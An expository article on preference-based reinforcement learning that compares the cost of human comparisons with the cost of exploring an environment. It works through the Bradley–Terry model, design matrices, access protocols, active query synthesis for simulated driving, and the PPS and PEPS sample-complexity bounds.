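# The cost of exploring for trajectories when learning rewards from preferences

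## Comparisons, trajectories and the ways to obtain them

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each thing the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good reward function, and a poor one can lead to behaviour that earns a high reward but is useless. In preference-based methods, a person instead picks the better of two records of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices. Researchers have applied the idea to robot arms, games and, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), language models.

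Each question asks for a comparison of two trajectories, or records of behaviour. A robot has to carry out a behaviour before anyone can judge it, and may not yet be able to, although a mathematical analysis can assume that any trajectory is available. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) lists the learner's inability to pick states, actions or trajectories at will, and its need to reach them through exploration, among the difficulties that separate the full problem from simpler ones.

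### From answers to a reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At each step the learner takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and that action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. One run of a policy is a rollout, which produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions. Some authors, including Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, work with endless episodes in which later rewards count for less, but their results carry over to fixed-length episodes.

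The learner cannot see the reward and must infer it from a limited number of answers, so most analyses assume that the reward has a simple form. A vector of d features describes each step. For a robot arm, these might be the speed of the gripper, its distance from the target and the force it applies. The sum of these vectors over a trajectory τ is φ(τ), and the reward is a weighted sum of its entries, θ·φ(τ), with unknown weights θ. For a language model, the features come from inside the network, and d is large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, lists values of d from 768 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3.

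The Bradley–Terry model connects the hidden reward to the answers. Write x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′) for the feature difference between two trajectories. The model then assumes

P(a person prefers τ to τ′) = σ(θ·x), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

θ·x is the reward gap between the two trajectories. At a gap of 0, people are equally likely to choose either one. They choose the better trajectory 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5. The noise in these choices is useful because how often people disagree with the majority answer shows the size of the gap, whereas a perfectly consistent judge's answers would show only which trajectory is better.

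Maximum likelihood does the fitting. Let y be 1 if the person chose τ and 0 if they chose τ′. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, which means minimising

−Σ [ y log σ(θ·x) + (1 − y) log σ(−θ·x) ]

over all comparisons so far. This is logistic regression on feature differences. The function is convex, so a standard solver will not get stuck in a false minimum. Each comparison pushes the weights along its own x, by an amount y − σ(θ·x), the difference between the answer and the predicted probability. An answer that the current weights already predict with near certainty hardly moves them.

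Only differences in reward enter the formula. If every trajectory's total reward rises by the same amount, no probability changes, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), this ambiguity is harmless because a uniform shift does not change the choice of policy. A more serious concern is that the model uses the same θ for everyone. Liu and colleagues describe extensions with a reliability parameter for each annotator, or a separate reward for each person or group, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues name richer preference models as future work.

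### What one comparison can teach

Because each comparison bears only on the direction of its own x, the learner needs a record of which directions it has already asked about. The design matrix is that record:

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ.

The sum runs over past comparisons, and λI is a small multiple of the identity matrix that keeps V invertible even when there are too few comparisons to make the sum invertible. Each term x xᵀ adds weight along x and none at right angles to it.

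With two features and λ = 1, 99 comparisons between trajectories that differ by 1 in the first feature and agree in the second give V diagonal entries of 100 and 1. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true weights lie inside an ellipsoid around the fitted ones, which is narrow in directions where V is large and wide where it is small. In this example, the error bound is ten times tighter for the first weight than for the second. Another comparison of the same kind raises the 100 to 101 and increases the determinant of V, a common one-number measure of the information gathered, by 1%. A comparison between trajectories that differ by 1 only in the second feature raises the 1 to 2 and doubles the determinant.

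D-optimal design, in statistics, means choosing measurements that make this determinant large. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) correspondingly advise a learner that can choose its questions to compare the pair whose feature difference is least covered by past observations. Neglecting a direction is risky even when the others are well known, because weak knowledge of θ in any one direction may be enough to make the learner rank responses wrongly (*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024).

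V is too generous in one respect, since it credits every comparison in full however predictable the answer was. The exact measure, the Fisher information, multiplies x xᵀ by σ′(g), the slope of the logistic curve at the reward gap g = θ·x. The inverse of that slope is

1/σ′(g) = 2 + e^g + e^(−g).

The value of 1/σ′ is 4 when the two trajectories are equally good, about 5 at a reward gap of 1, about 150 at a gap of 5 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10. At a gap of 10, people choose the worse trajectory roughly once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few hundred answers would look the same whether the true gap were 9 or 11. The symbol κ stands for the largest value of 1/σ′ over all the gaps a problem allows.

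κ enters directly into the number of comparisons that the theory asks for. Zhu and colleagues work with its inverse, and in their error bound the comparisons needed for a given accuracy grow with κ squared. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues improve this to growth in proportion to κ. Both are worst-case guarantees, and a careful choice of questions can do better. With a single feature of weight 1, the information in a comparison is g²σ′(g), which peaks at about 0.44 when the gap is near 2.4 and has fallen to 0.0045 at a gap of 10. With many features there is more room: the best pairs differ a great deal in their features while their total rewards stay close.

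This loss arises however the learner obtains trajectories, because it depends only on which pair the person sees and how people answer. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses it in language models, where any answer can be sampled and there is no environment to explore. The bounds proved for earlier algorithms of this type grew exponentially with the range of the reward, partly because the algorithms compared each new answer with one from a weak, fixed model, which the new answer nearly always beat. Chen and colleagues periodically replaced that model with a better one and reduced the growth to a polynomial. κ therefore affects how many comparisons people must make, and exploration affects κ only indirectly, by limiting which pairs the learner can choose from.

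### Four kinds of access

Under free access, the learner can build any trajectory on demand without exploring for it. Much of the work on choosing good questions assumes something close to this. For instance, the algorithm in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) selects the most informative pairs from a given set and can select the same pair more than once. The assumption suits a stock of finished texts, but for behaviour in a physical environment it requires that somebody already knows which trajectories can happen.

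Simulator access is weaker. The learner can place the system in any state and try any action, and it then sees a next state drawn at random from the true probabilities. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the common technical name for this access, a generative model. Because the learner can't choose the next state, it must assemble a trajectory from steps that really occurred, and each step requires a query. It also needs a program that imitates the environment and a way to name states it has never seen. Naming unseen states is often impossible. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) explains that in large environments the learner may not know which states exist or are plausible.

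Reset access, also called a local simulator, avoids the problem by letting the learner return only to states it has already visited. Most simulators can support this by saving and loading checkpoints. Few methods use it. According to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), almost all research on algorithms assumes that the learner sees only trajectories, even though simulators are a standard tool of the field.

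Under rollout-only access, which most papers call online reinforcement learning, the learner submits a policy, the policy runs from the given starting state to the end of the episode, and the learner sees the resulting trajectory. To return to a state it reached at step 40, the learner has to start again, with no guarantee that the first 39 steps will go the same way. This protocol comes closest to learning in the real world because the learner needs neither a model of the environment nor a way to restore it to an earlier state.

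Li's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, ranks access protocols by which ones can imitate others. A learner with simulator access can do everything that reset access permits, and a learner with reset access can ignore the resets and run plain rollouts. A stronger protocol therefore never makes a problem harder, but it may not make the problem manageable. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) studied learners that must find the best policy in a given class when the number of states is very large. They proved that reset access does not make this search efficient in general, even when the class contains an optimal policy.

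### A lock with ten steps

A small example shows how large these differences are. A lock has ten steps, and at each step the learner chooses one of two actions. The right action leads to the next step, and the wrong one ends the episode. The lock opens after ten right actions. This old problem is usually called the combination lock, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons.

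A learner that acts at random opens the lock with probability (1/2)^10, or once in 1,024 episodes on average. Each additional step doubles the expected number of episodes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states that, in general, uniform play needs on the order of 2^H episodes, where H is the number of steps. Observing the reward does not help, since every failed episode earns zero.

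The states are more informative than the reward. If an episode ends at step 4, the action taken there was wrong, so the other of the two actions must be right. A learner that remembers this fails at most once at each of the ten steps, so it opens the lock by its eleventh episode. It searches 20 combinations of state and action rather than 1,024 action sequences. This works only if the lock responds the same way every time. If the right action sometimes failed, the learner would have to repeat its attempts, because a single failure would not show that an action was wrong.

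With reset access, a learner that fails at step 4 can reload the state before the mistake and take the other action instead of returning to the start. It therefore needs at most two steps for each stage of the lock. Simulator access takes the same number of steps here, but lets the learner work through the stages in any order.

| Access | Interaction needed to obtain a trajectory that opens the lock |
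|---|---|
| Free | None |
| Simulator | At most 20 steps |
| Reset | At most 20 steps |
| Rollout-only, with memory of failures | At most 11 episodes (65 steps) |
| Rollout-only, acting at random | 1,024 episodes on average (about 2,046 steps) |

Free access requires no interaction because someone can write the trajectory down, but that person must already know which of the 1,024 sequences opens the lock. Any of the other 1,023 would show a person a lock that opens after a wrong action, which this lock never does. Free access therefore assumes that someone has already explored the lock or knows its mechanism for some other reason.

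Suppose one of the d features records whether the lock opened. Until some rollout opens it, this feature is zero in every trajectory the learner has, and so in every feature difference x. The design matrix therefore stays at λ in that direction however many questions people answer, and the learner cannot find out how much people value an open lock until it has a trajectory with one to show them. After one successful rollout, the learner can get exactly the same information from comparisons as it would under free access.

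### Two counts of cost

Learning a reward from preferences has two costs. The comparison cost is the number of questions that people answer, and the interaction cost is the number of steps or episodes that the system spends in its environment. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) count separately how much of each is needed to find an ε-optimal policy, one whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. They do so because comparisons come from human workers and trajectories come from the environment, and the human answers often cost more. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) also separate the two costs when they describe that work in their review of the field, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Because answers are scarce, the planning method in *UBP2* (2026) treats questions as a limited budget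 and explores in order to use that budget well.

The number of comparisons and the number of trajectories do not determine each other. Each comparison shows a person two trajectories, but trajectories can be reused in new pairs, so 100 of them allow 4,950 different comparisons. A method can also ask for few comparisons and still need many trajectories, because many are never shown to a person. In the protocol of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, for example, the learner runs two policies in each round and may then ask for a comparison or skip it. If the environment is unknown, the learner also needs trajectories after fitting a reward, to find a policy that earns it.

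Li counts a single transition as one sample under simulator access, but a whole episode as one sample under reset or rollout-only access. The two counts can differ by a factor of up to H, which the thesis deliberately ignores. On the lock, for example, the same worst case is 11 episodes or 65 steps.

Whether exploration or comparisons take more time depends on the machine. Suppose a person needs ten seconds for a comparison. In a simulation that runs a thousand episodes a second, even random play opens the lock in about a second, which is less time than a single comparison takes. On a physical robot that takes thirty seconds per attempt, including the reset, the same 1,024 episodes last eight and a half hours, long enough for a person to make about 3,000 comparisons. The learner that remembers its failures needs at most five and a half minutes on the same robot, so careful exploration saves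 far more time there than in the fast simulation.

Learners with more flexible access to the environment also tend to need fewer resources per step. Software that runs episodes with little time and compute can usually save and restore its state, so a learner in simulation often needs fewer steps as well. A robot arm that has knocked over a glass cannot return to the moment before, so it has rollout-only access, and each of its episodes takes more resources.

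## Driving trajectories built to order

Trajectories for a simulated car take little effort to produce. Equations can predict where a car will go after any sequence of steering and acceleration commands, so a computer can generate a trajectory without anyone driving. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used such a motion model in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. For each question, their algorithm computed two trajectories for the same car in traffic, choosing the pair so that the person's answer would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. They asked for comparisons because people find it difficult to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or to rate one with a number.

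No real car moves during this process, so learning requires only people's answers and computing time.

### How the algorithm builds a question

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) states the method mathematically before extending it. The motion model takes the current state of the road, the car's commands and the other cars' actions, and returns the next state. A question therefore consists of a starting state s₀, a sequence of actions u_O for the other cars, and two command sequences, u_A and u_B, for the car that the person will judge. Running the model on these inputs produces two trajectories, τ_A and τ_B, which automatically obey the car's physics.

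The reward is θ·φ(τ), as before, and Bıyık and Sadigh use four features for driving: how well the car keeps to its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other vehicles. Someone has to write a formula for each feature. For the same driving problem, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) score speed v as −(v − 1)² in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, so the car loses reward as its speed moves above or below the target of 1.

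The algorithm keeps a belief, a probability distribution over all weight vectors θ of length at most 1, rather than a single estimate of θ. The limit on length matters little, because doubling every weight does not change which trajectory is better. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each θ by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer. The resulting distribution has no convenient formula, so the algorithm represents it by a sample of weight vectors (1,000 in Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments).

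To speed up the sampling, they replace the logistic probability of preferring τ_A with min(1, e^(θ·x)), where x is again the feature difference between the two trajectories. If the person prefers τ_A, the update doesn't reduce the belief in weights θ that give τ_A the higher reward. For weights that give τ_B the higher reward, it reduces the belief by about 10% if the reward gap is 0.1 and by 95% if the gap is 3.

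The rule for choosing the next question is volume removal. "Volume" here means the total belief before the algorithm rescales it to sum to 1. If the person prefers τ_A, the answer removes a share 1 − P(τ_A preferred | θ) of the belief in each θ, and E stands for the average over the sampled weights. The learner does not know which answer it will get, so it takes the smaller of the two possible removals and makes that as large as it can:

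max over s₀, u_O, u_A, u_B of min{ E[1 − P(τ_A preferred | θ)], E[1 − P(τ_B preferred | θ)] }

A pair scores badly if nearly all the sampled weights predict the same answer, because that answer would remove almost none of the belief. Under the simplified probability, two nearly identical trajectories also score badly, since neither answer strongly contradicts any weights. (The exact logistic formula would give them the top score, because either answer would halve the belief everywhere without favouring any weights.) The best pairs split the belief evenly and differ greatly in their features.

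A quasi-Newton solver, which repeatedly adjusts the commands to improve the score, searches for the best pair. The person answers, the algorithm updates the belief and draws a new sample, and the solver starts again. This procedure looks only one question ahead, but Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on how many questions it needs. In Bıyık and Sadigh's statement of the result, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible plan would if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Asking three times as many questions therefore guarantees at least 95% of that volume. The guarantee depends on the solver finding the best pair every time.

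### Two features on a circle

Suppose only two features matter, speed and clearance from other cars, and the person always picks the better trajectory. Since only the direction of θ affects the answers, the candidate weights form a circle.

The first question shows two trajectories with equal clearance and different speeds. If the person prefers the faster one, 180 degrees of possible weight directions remain. A second question, with equal speeds and different clearances, cuts this to 90. In the third, one trajectory has one more unit of speed and one less unit of clearance than the other. If the person chooses it, speed has the larger weight and 45 degrees remain. The fourth question should trade one unit of speed for about 2.4 units of clearance, which splits the remaining range in half. After ten such questions, the range is about a third of a degree.

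Each question needs a pair of trajectories with a particular exchange rate, and a learner that can compute trajectories freely adjusts the commands until it has one. If the trajectories instead come from recordings made on an empty road, clearance never varies. The first answer still halves the circle, but every later question repeats the same cut, so 180 degrees remain however many questions the learner asks. Noisier answers would reveal more about the weight on speed but nothing about clearance, whose entry in the design matrix would stay at λ.

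A more varied stock can fail in a way that is harder to notice. If every pair either differs in a single feature or trades one feature for an equal amount of another, the search stops at 45 degrees, and more questions from the stock cannot narrow the range.

### Does building the pairs help?

Sadigh and colleagues found that, in simulated driving, their algorithm converged to the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose questions actively and methods that did not synthesise them. They then ran a study with real people. Katz and colleagues report that different participants' answers led to similar reward functions.

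Bıyık and Sadigh tested the same one-question-at-a-time method on further tasks. They drew true weights at random, had a simulated person answer according to them, and measured the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights. In their first system, which was artificial, the commands were the features, so the learner could obtain any feature difference directly. Over ten runs with noisy answers, the one-at-a-time method needed fewer questions than the other methods, and random questions did worst.

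The advantage did not carry over to every task with real dynamics. The one-at-a-time method performed poorly on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, and on Tosser, where a robot throws a ball towards baskets, even though the simulated person made no errors. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the solver is responsible, because the score has many local peaks and a method that climbs from its starting point can end on a low one. Even with a motion model that perfectly predicts the result of any commands, it can be hard to find commands that lead to a desired pair of trajectories.

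### Waiting for the next question

It is also slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured the average time to generate one question with the original method and with successive elimination, the best of their batch methods.

| Task | One question at a time | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 s | 5.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 s | 4.1 s |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Swimmer | 188.9 s | 4.1 s |
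| Tosser | 149.3 s | 3.9 s |

Stanford News' *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* also reports waits of up to three minutes with the earlier comparison method. At these speeds, computing 150 driving questions takes 3.3 hours one at a time and 14 minutes in batches.

The batch method saves time by replacing the continuous search with a fixed set of candidates. It draws 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance and computes their feature differences once. For each batch, it scores the pairs against the current belief and keeps the best 200. High-scoring pairs tend to resemble each other, so asking about the top ten would waste questions. Successive elimination instead finds the two most similar pairs, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. In the artificial system, successive elimination beat simply taking the top ten, and every batch method beat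 random questions, but all the batch methods needed more answers than the one-at-a-time method. This is because the learner updates its belief only after ten answers, so later questions in a batch cannot draw on earlier answers.

Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that part of the measured saving comes from preparing the stock in advance. They argue that the original method would still be slow with a prepared stock, because it has to draw a new sample of weights after every answer.

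Generating half a million pairs, or a million trajectories, is practical in a simulator but would take nearly a year of continuous operation on a machine that needs thirty seconds per trajectory. The set of trajectories is also fixed, so the problem of the empty road returns, because the learner can query only differences that random commands happen to produce.

The batch method produced usable behaviour with real people. Ten users each answered 150 questions for driving and 150 for Tosser. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), a later account of the work, gives their ages as 18 to 53. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving when the speed was fixed and the system controlled only the steering. Tosser took about 100. Most users wanted much the same from the car, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another treated some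 collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The weights learned for these two users remained more uncertain than everyone else's.

### Trajectories that nobody would drive

A solver that looks for large feature differences does not favour sensible driving. Katz and colleagues show a question that compares a car repeatedly crashing into another vehicle with one leaving the road and driving backwards. The answer is informative because the question sets collisions against lane keeping, but neither trajectory resembles anything a driver would consider. Such a question is harmless in a simulator, but Bıyık and Sadigh caution that a safety-critical system would need further research to keep the optimiser from trying unsafe commands.

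A robot that simply minimises its own uncertainty can also end up asking questions that are very difficult for a person, which leads to wrong answers and indecision. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes choosing questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights θ. This equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. The subtraction penalises close calls, where even a person with known preferences would hesitate, and gives two identical trajectories a score of zero.

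Easy questions can still be absurd, however. The question with the crashing car came from the information-gain rule. Katz and colleagues therefore restrict the trajectories themselves. From the sampled weights, their algorithm picks two vectors θ_i and θ_j that maximise

p(θ_i) p(θ_j) + μ‖θ_i − θ_j‖.

The first term favours weights that are plausible given the answers so far, the second favours weights that are far apart, and μ sets the balance between them. A solver then computes the best trajectory for each weight vector, so the person compares two trajectories that each serve a coherent goal. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) had applied the same restriction to a prepared pool of 7,000 questions, built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. It excluded reward functions that encouraged the car to crash.

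Requiring realistic trajectories narrows the choice of pairs and may exclude the most informative one. The study by Katz and colleagues did not measure this loss, because all 15 participants, each a licensed driver, saw only realistic questions during learning. Each participant answered 100 chosen questions and then 75 standard test questions. The researchers compared a reward with four hand-written features against one with an additional feature that a neural network learned from the answers. The additional feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%.

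The method also assumes that its features capture what matters to each driver. A learner with four features can test every direction among them and still miss a preference that depends on something else. This may be part of why the preferences of Sadigh and colleagues' participants looked alike, and Katz and colleagues suggest that distinguishing personal driving styles may require more expressive features.

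### Choosing the road as well

Optimal trajectories can also fail to distinguish between drivers with different preferences. On an empty road, a cautious driver and a reckless one who both like speed may drive in exactly the same way, so comparing their trajectories teaches nothing. They would drive differently behind a slow truck. The 2017 method could in principle create such situations, since it optimised the starting state and the other cars' actions, among other quantities. Bıyık and Sadigh held the other cars' actions fixed in their experiments to obtain more realistic trajectories.

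*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment for each question as well as the trajectories. Its algorithm runs one search inside another. The inner search samples weights from the belief, keeps a varied subset, computes a good trajectory for each and returns the pair with the highest information gain. The outer search changes the environment and runs the inner search again. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the environments tried so far to pick a promising one to try next. Depending on the task, the algorithm can change the wind in Lunar Lander, the position of objects on a table over which a robot carries coffee, or the surface of streets on a delivery route.

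Tung and colleagues first tested CRED on ten simulated users with different weights. The correlation between true and learned rewards reached 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 in the tabletop task and 0.906 in navigation. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in Lunar Lander and within 10 in the tabletop task. A competing learner followed the policy that was best under its average belief, but acted at random a quarter of the time. Its correlation levelled off at about 0.6, and it found no informative questions after roughly the eighth, because it had access only to the features in its one environment.

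Picking environments at random was usually worse than searching for them. The exception was navigation, where random behaviour in random environments was competitive. Those trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so their features varied more. But participants in a 25-person study found them harder to interpret. Each participant answered six questions per task under each of three methods.

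| Method | Correlation, table | Correlation, navigation | Mental workload | Ease of choosing (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random behaviour, random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Policy from the average belief | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

The figures are medians, and a lower workload is better. CRED's lead on the table over random behaviour was not statistically significant. Tung and colleagues told the participants to prefer trajectories that kept the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, because they needed a known reward to measure accuracy against. The study therefore shows how well six answers convey an assigned preference. Conveying an assigned preference may be easier than working out one's own.

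The method needs few answers but a lot of computation, which Tung and colleagues name as a limitation. If the outer search tried ten environments and the inner search five weight vectors in each, a single question would require fifty optimised trajectories. For the table and the street map, planning algorithms compute these trajectories from a known model. For Lunar Lander, Tung and colleagues train policies by reinforcement learning, which takes many simulated episodes. The method therefore uses more interaction there to reduce the number of comparisons, which is practical because the episodes are simulated. On a physical table, somebody would also have to move the laptop and the headphones before the robot could perform the trajectories for the next question.

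## The same problem solved with and without a simulator

A car's motion follows known equations, but in many environments the learner must try an action to find out what it leads to. How much exploration this takes depends on where the learner may start. Xu and colleagues designed two methods for the same problem. Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) has simulator access, so it can start from any state. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) has rollout-only access, so it must reach a state before it can try anything there. Both methods ask people the same kind of question, so the difference in how much exploration they need comes from PEPS having to reach the states.

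Each of the S states belongs to one step of the episode. A reviewer of Xu and colleagues' paper pointed out that if the learner can be in the same place at any step, that place counts as H different states, which makes S larger than it first appears. A policy's expected total reward lies between 0 and 1, so with ε = 0.1 the learner may lose up to a tenth of the largest possible reward.

### Finding the best action by duels

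Both methods look for the best action in each state directly, without fitting a reward function, using algorithms for the dueling bandits problem. In this problem, as described in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018), the learner has a fixed set of options and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. Each option beats each other option with a fixed probability that the learner doesn't know.

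Sequential elimination is a simple way to find the best option. The algorithm picks two options at random and compares them repeatedly until one is clearly better. It drops the worse one, compares the winner with another random option, and continues until only one remains. The more similar two options are, the more comparisons this takes. Similarly, telling a coin that lands heads 52% of the time from a fair one takes on the order of 1/0.02² = 2,500 tosses, and halving the difference to 1 percentage point raises that to 10,000.

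### Working backwards from the last step

PPS begins with the states at the last step, where one more action ends the episode. It places the simulator in one of these states and tries an action, then returns to the state and tries another. A person says which result is better, and the dueling algorithm keeps choosing pairs of actions until it has a winner for that state.

PPS then moves one step back. From a state there, it takes action a and then follows the winning actions it has already found to the end of the episode. It does the same with action a′, and the person compares the two trajectories. Both start in the same state and follow the same policy after the first action, so any difference in expected reward comes from that action. PPS repeats this for every state, working back to the start of the episode.

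*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) analyses a setting where the learner offers two actions in each state it visits and observes a choice between them. This feedback differs from the duels above, and neither kind reduces directly to the other.

Errors add up over the H states of an episode, so a policy is within ε of optimal if its action in every state is within ε/H of the best one available there. With S = 20, A = 4, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs an accuracy of 0.02 in each state. If a difference of 0.02 in expected reward also changes the chance of winning a duel by 0.02, each action needs about 2,500 comparisons. Four actions in each of 20 states then need 200,000 comparisons, which is H²SA/ε². Each comparison requires rollouts of at most H steps, which gives H³SA/ε², or 1 million simulator steps.

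### Reaching the state first

PEPS also works backwards and runs the same duels. To reach a target state s, it assigns a reward of 1 for arriving in s and 0 otherwise. The learner can compute this reward itself, so this stage requires no preference queries.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learns to collect the artificial reward. Xu and colleagues chose EULER, which Zanette and Brunskill (2019) introduced in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*. Its guarantee is tighter when the achievable reward is small, which suits the artificial reward because the agent can collect it at most once per episode.

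In each episode, EULER supplies a policy that runs until the target's step. If the learner has reached s, it takes action a and then follows the actions that won the comparisons at later steps. The next time it reaches s, it takes a′ instead, and a person compares the two trajectories. An episode that reaches a different state uses the same number of steps but only helps EULER learn how to reach s. On the ten-step lock, PEPS would start with the last step, so it would have to learn the first nine right actions before a person could make the first comparison.

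Xu and colleagues give bounds for two versions of PEPS. The early-stopping version, like PPS, ends the duels in a state once it finds an action accurate to about ε/H. The full-run version runs the same number of episodes for every target state and continues the duels throughout. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses the same example as before.

| | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|
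| PPS (simulator) | H²SA/ε² = 200,000 | H³SA/ε² = 1 million |
| PEPS, early-stopping | H²SA/ε² = 200,000 | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε = 1 billion |
| PEPS, full-run | HS²A/ε² = 800,000 | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε = 804 million |
| Lower bound | SA/ε² = 8,000 | HSA/ε² = 40,000 |

With early stopping, exploration adds no comparisons at all but multiplies the bound on steps by a thousand.

The figures for PPS and PEPS are upper bounds. They show how the numbers of comparisons and steps grow with S, A, H and ε, but they do not predict how many would be needed in practice, because the missing constants can be large. For example, a small reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model changes the chance of winning by only a quarter of that difference, which alone multiplies the number of comparisons by 16. The upper bounds are also far above the lower bounds. For comparisons, PPS and early-stopping PEPS are both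 at 25 times the lower bound. For steps, PPS is again at 25 times the lower bound, while both versions of PEPS exceed it by a factor of at least 20,000. The numbers that exploration truly requires could lie anywhere between the lower and upper bounds, which is why general lower bounds on exploration matter.

### Where the billion steps come from

The H³S²A/ε³ term comes from states that are hard to reach. PEPS can neglect a state if no policy reaches it with a probability above ε/(2S), which is 0.25% in the example. Since the total reward is at most 1, choosing badly in all such states loses at most ε/2. But a state that is only slightly easier to reach still needs 10,000 arrivals for its duels. If the best policy for reaching it gets there once in 200 episodes, those arrivals take 2 million episodes, or 10 million steps. Twenty such states take 200 million steps.

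The other 800 million steps are spent learning how to reach each state. EULER is guaranteed to reach a target state at most about S²AH² fewer times than the best policy would, or 40,000 fewer in the example. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in 200 episodes, EULER isn't guaranteed to reach it at all until it has run about 8 million episodes. Multiplying by 20 states and five steps per episode gives the 800 million steps, or S⁴AH³/ε in general.

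This kind of initial sampling requirement is called a burn-in cost, and later work has reduced it. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed it from the general guarantee for learning with numeric rewards. A rough calculation with the paper's bound on expected regret lowers the steering term by a factor of S, from 800 million steps to 40 million. The paper also proves that, with numeric rewards, rollout-only access needs at most SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A simulator cannot improve on the order of this number. This does not establish the same result for duels between trajectories, but it suggests that much of the thousandfold gap between PPS and PEPS comes from the method rather than from the lack of a simulator.

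PEPS also searches for each target state separately. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows that a learner can find good policies for M known rewards together, using an amount of exploration that grows with log M instead of M.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses an interface that estimates rewards from comparisons and passes them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When people compare single state–action pairs, this takes H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons. The episode bound has neither the S² nor the S⁴ factor of PEPS, but the bounds are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step. Unlike PEPS, their method also requires the exact formula that links reward differences to answers.

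### Less accuracy for rare states

Full-run PEPS saves steps by learning less about states that are hard to reach. Excluding the burn-in, it runs HSA/ε² = 40,000 episodes for each target state. If the learner can always reach a state, it arrives 40,000 times, which allows about 10,000 comparisons per action and an error of about 0.01. If it can reach a state only 1% of the time, it arrives 400 times, and the error is about 0.1.

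The larger error does little harm because no policy visits the rare state often. The error's effect on the total reward is at most 1% of 0.1, or 0.001, compared with 0.01 for the state that the learner can always reach. Early-stopping PEPS would require an error of 0.02 in both states. Reaching that in the rare state would take a million episodes and would reduce the error's effect on the total reward from 0.001 to 0.0002.

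The same reasoning covers all the states together. Write μ(s) for the highest probability with which any policy reaches s, and P(s) for the probability that the optimal policy reaches it. Full-run PEPS learns each state to an error of about ε/√(μ(s)SH). The total loss is then at most

Σ P(s) · ε/√(μ(s)SH) ≤ (ε/√(SH)) · Σ √P(s) ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds because P(s) is never larger than μ(s). The second holds because the probabilities P(s) add up to H, so the sum of their square roots cannot exceed √(SH). In the example, full-run PEPS is more accurate than early-stopping PEPS in states with μ(s) above 25% and less accurate in the rest.

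These weights are specific to one environment, because a state that is rare there may be common in another. Neither version fits a reward, so the learner can reuse only its policy in a new environment.

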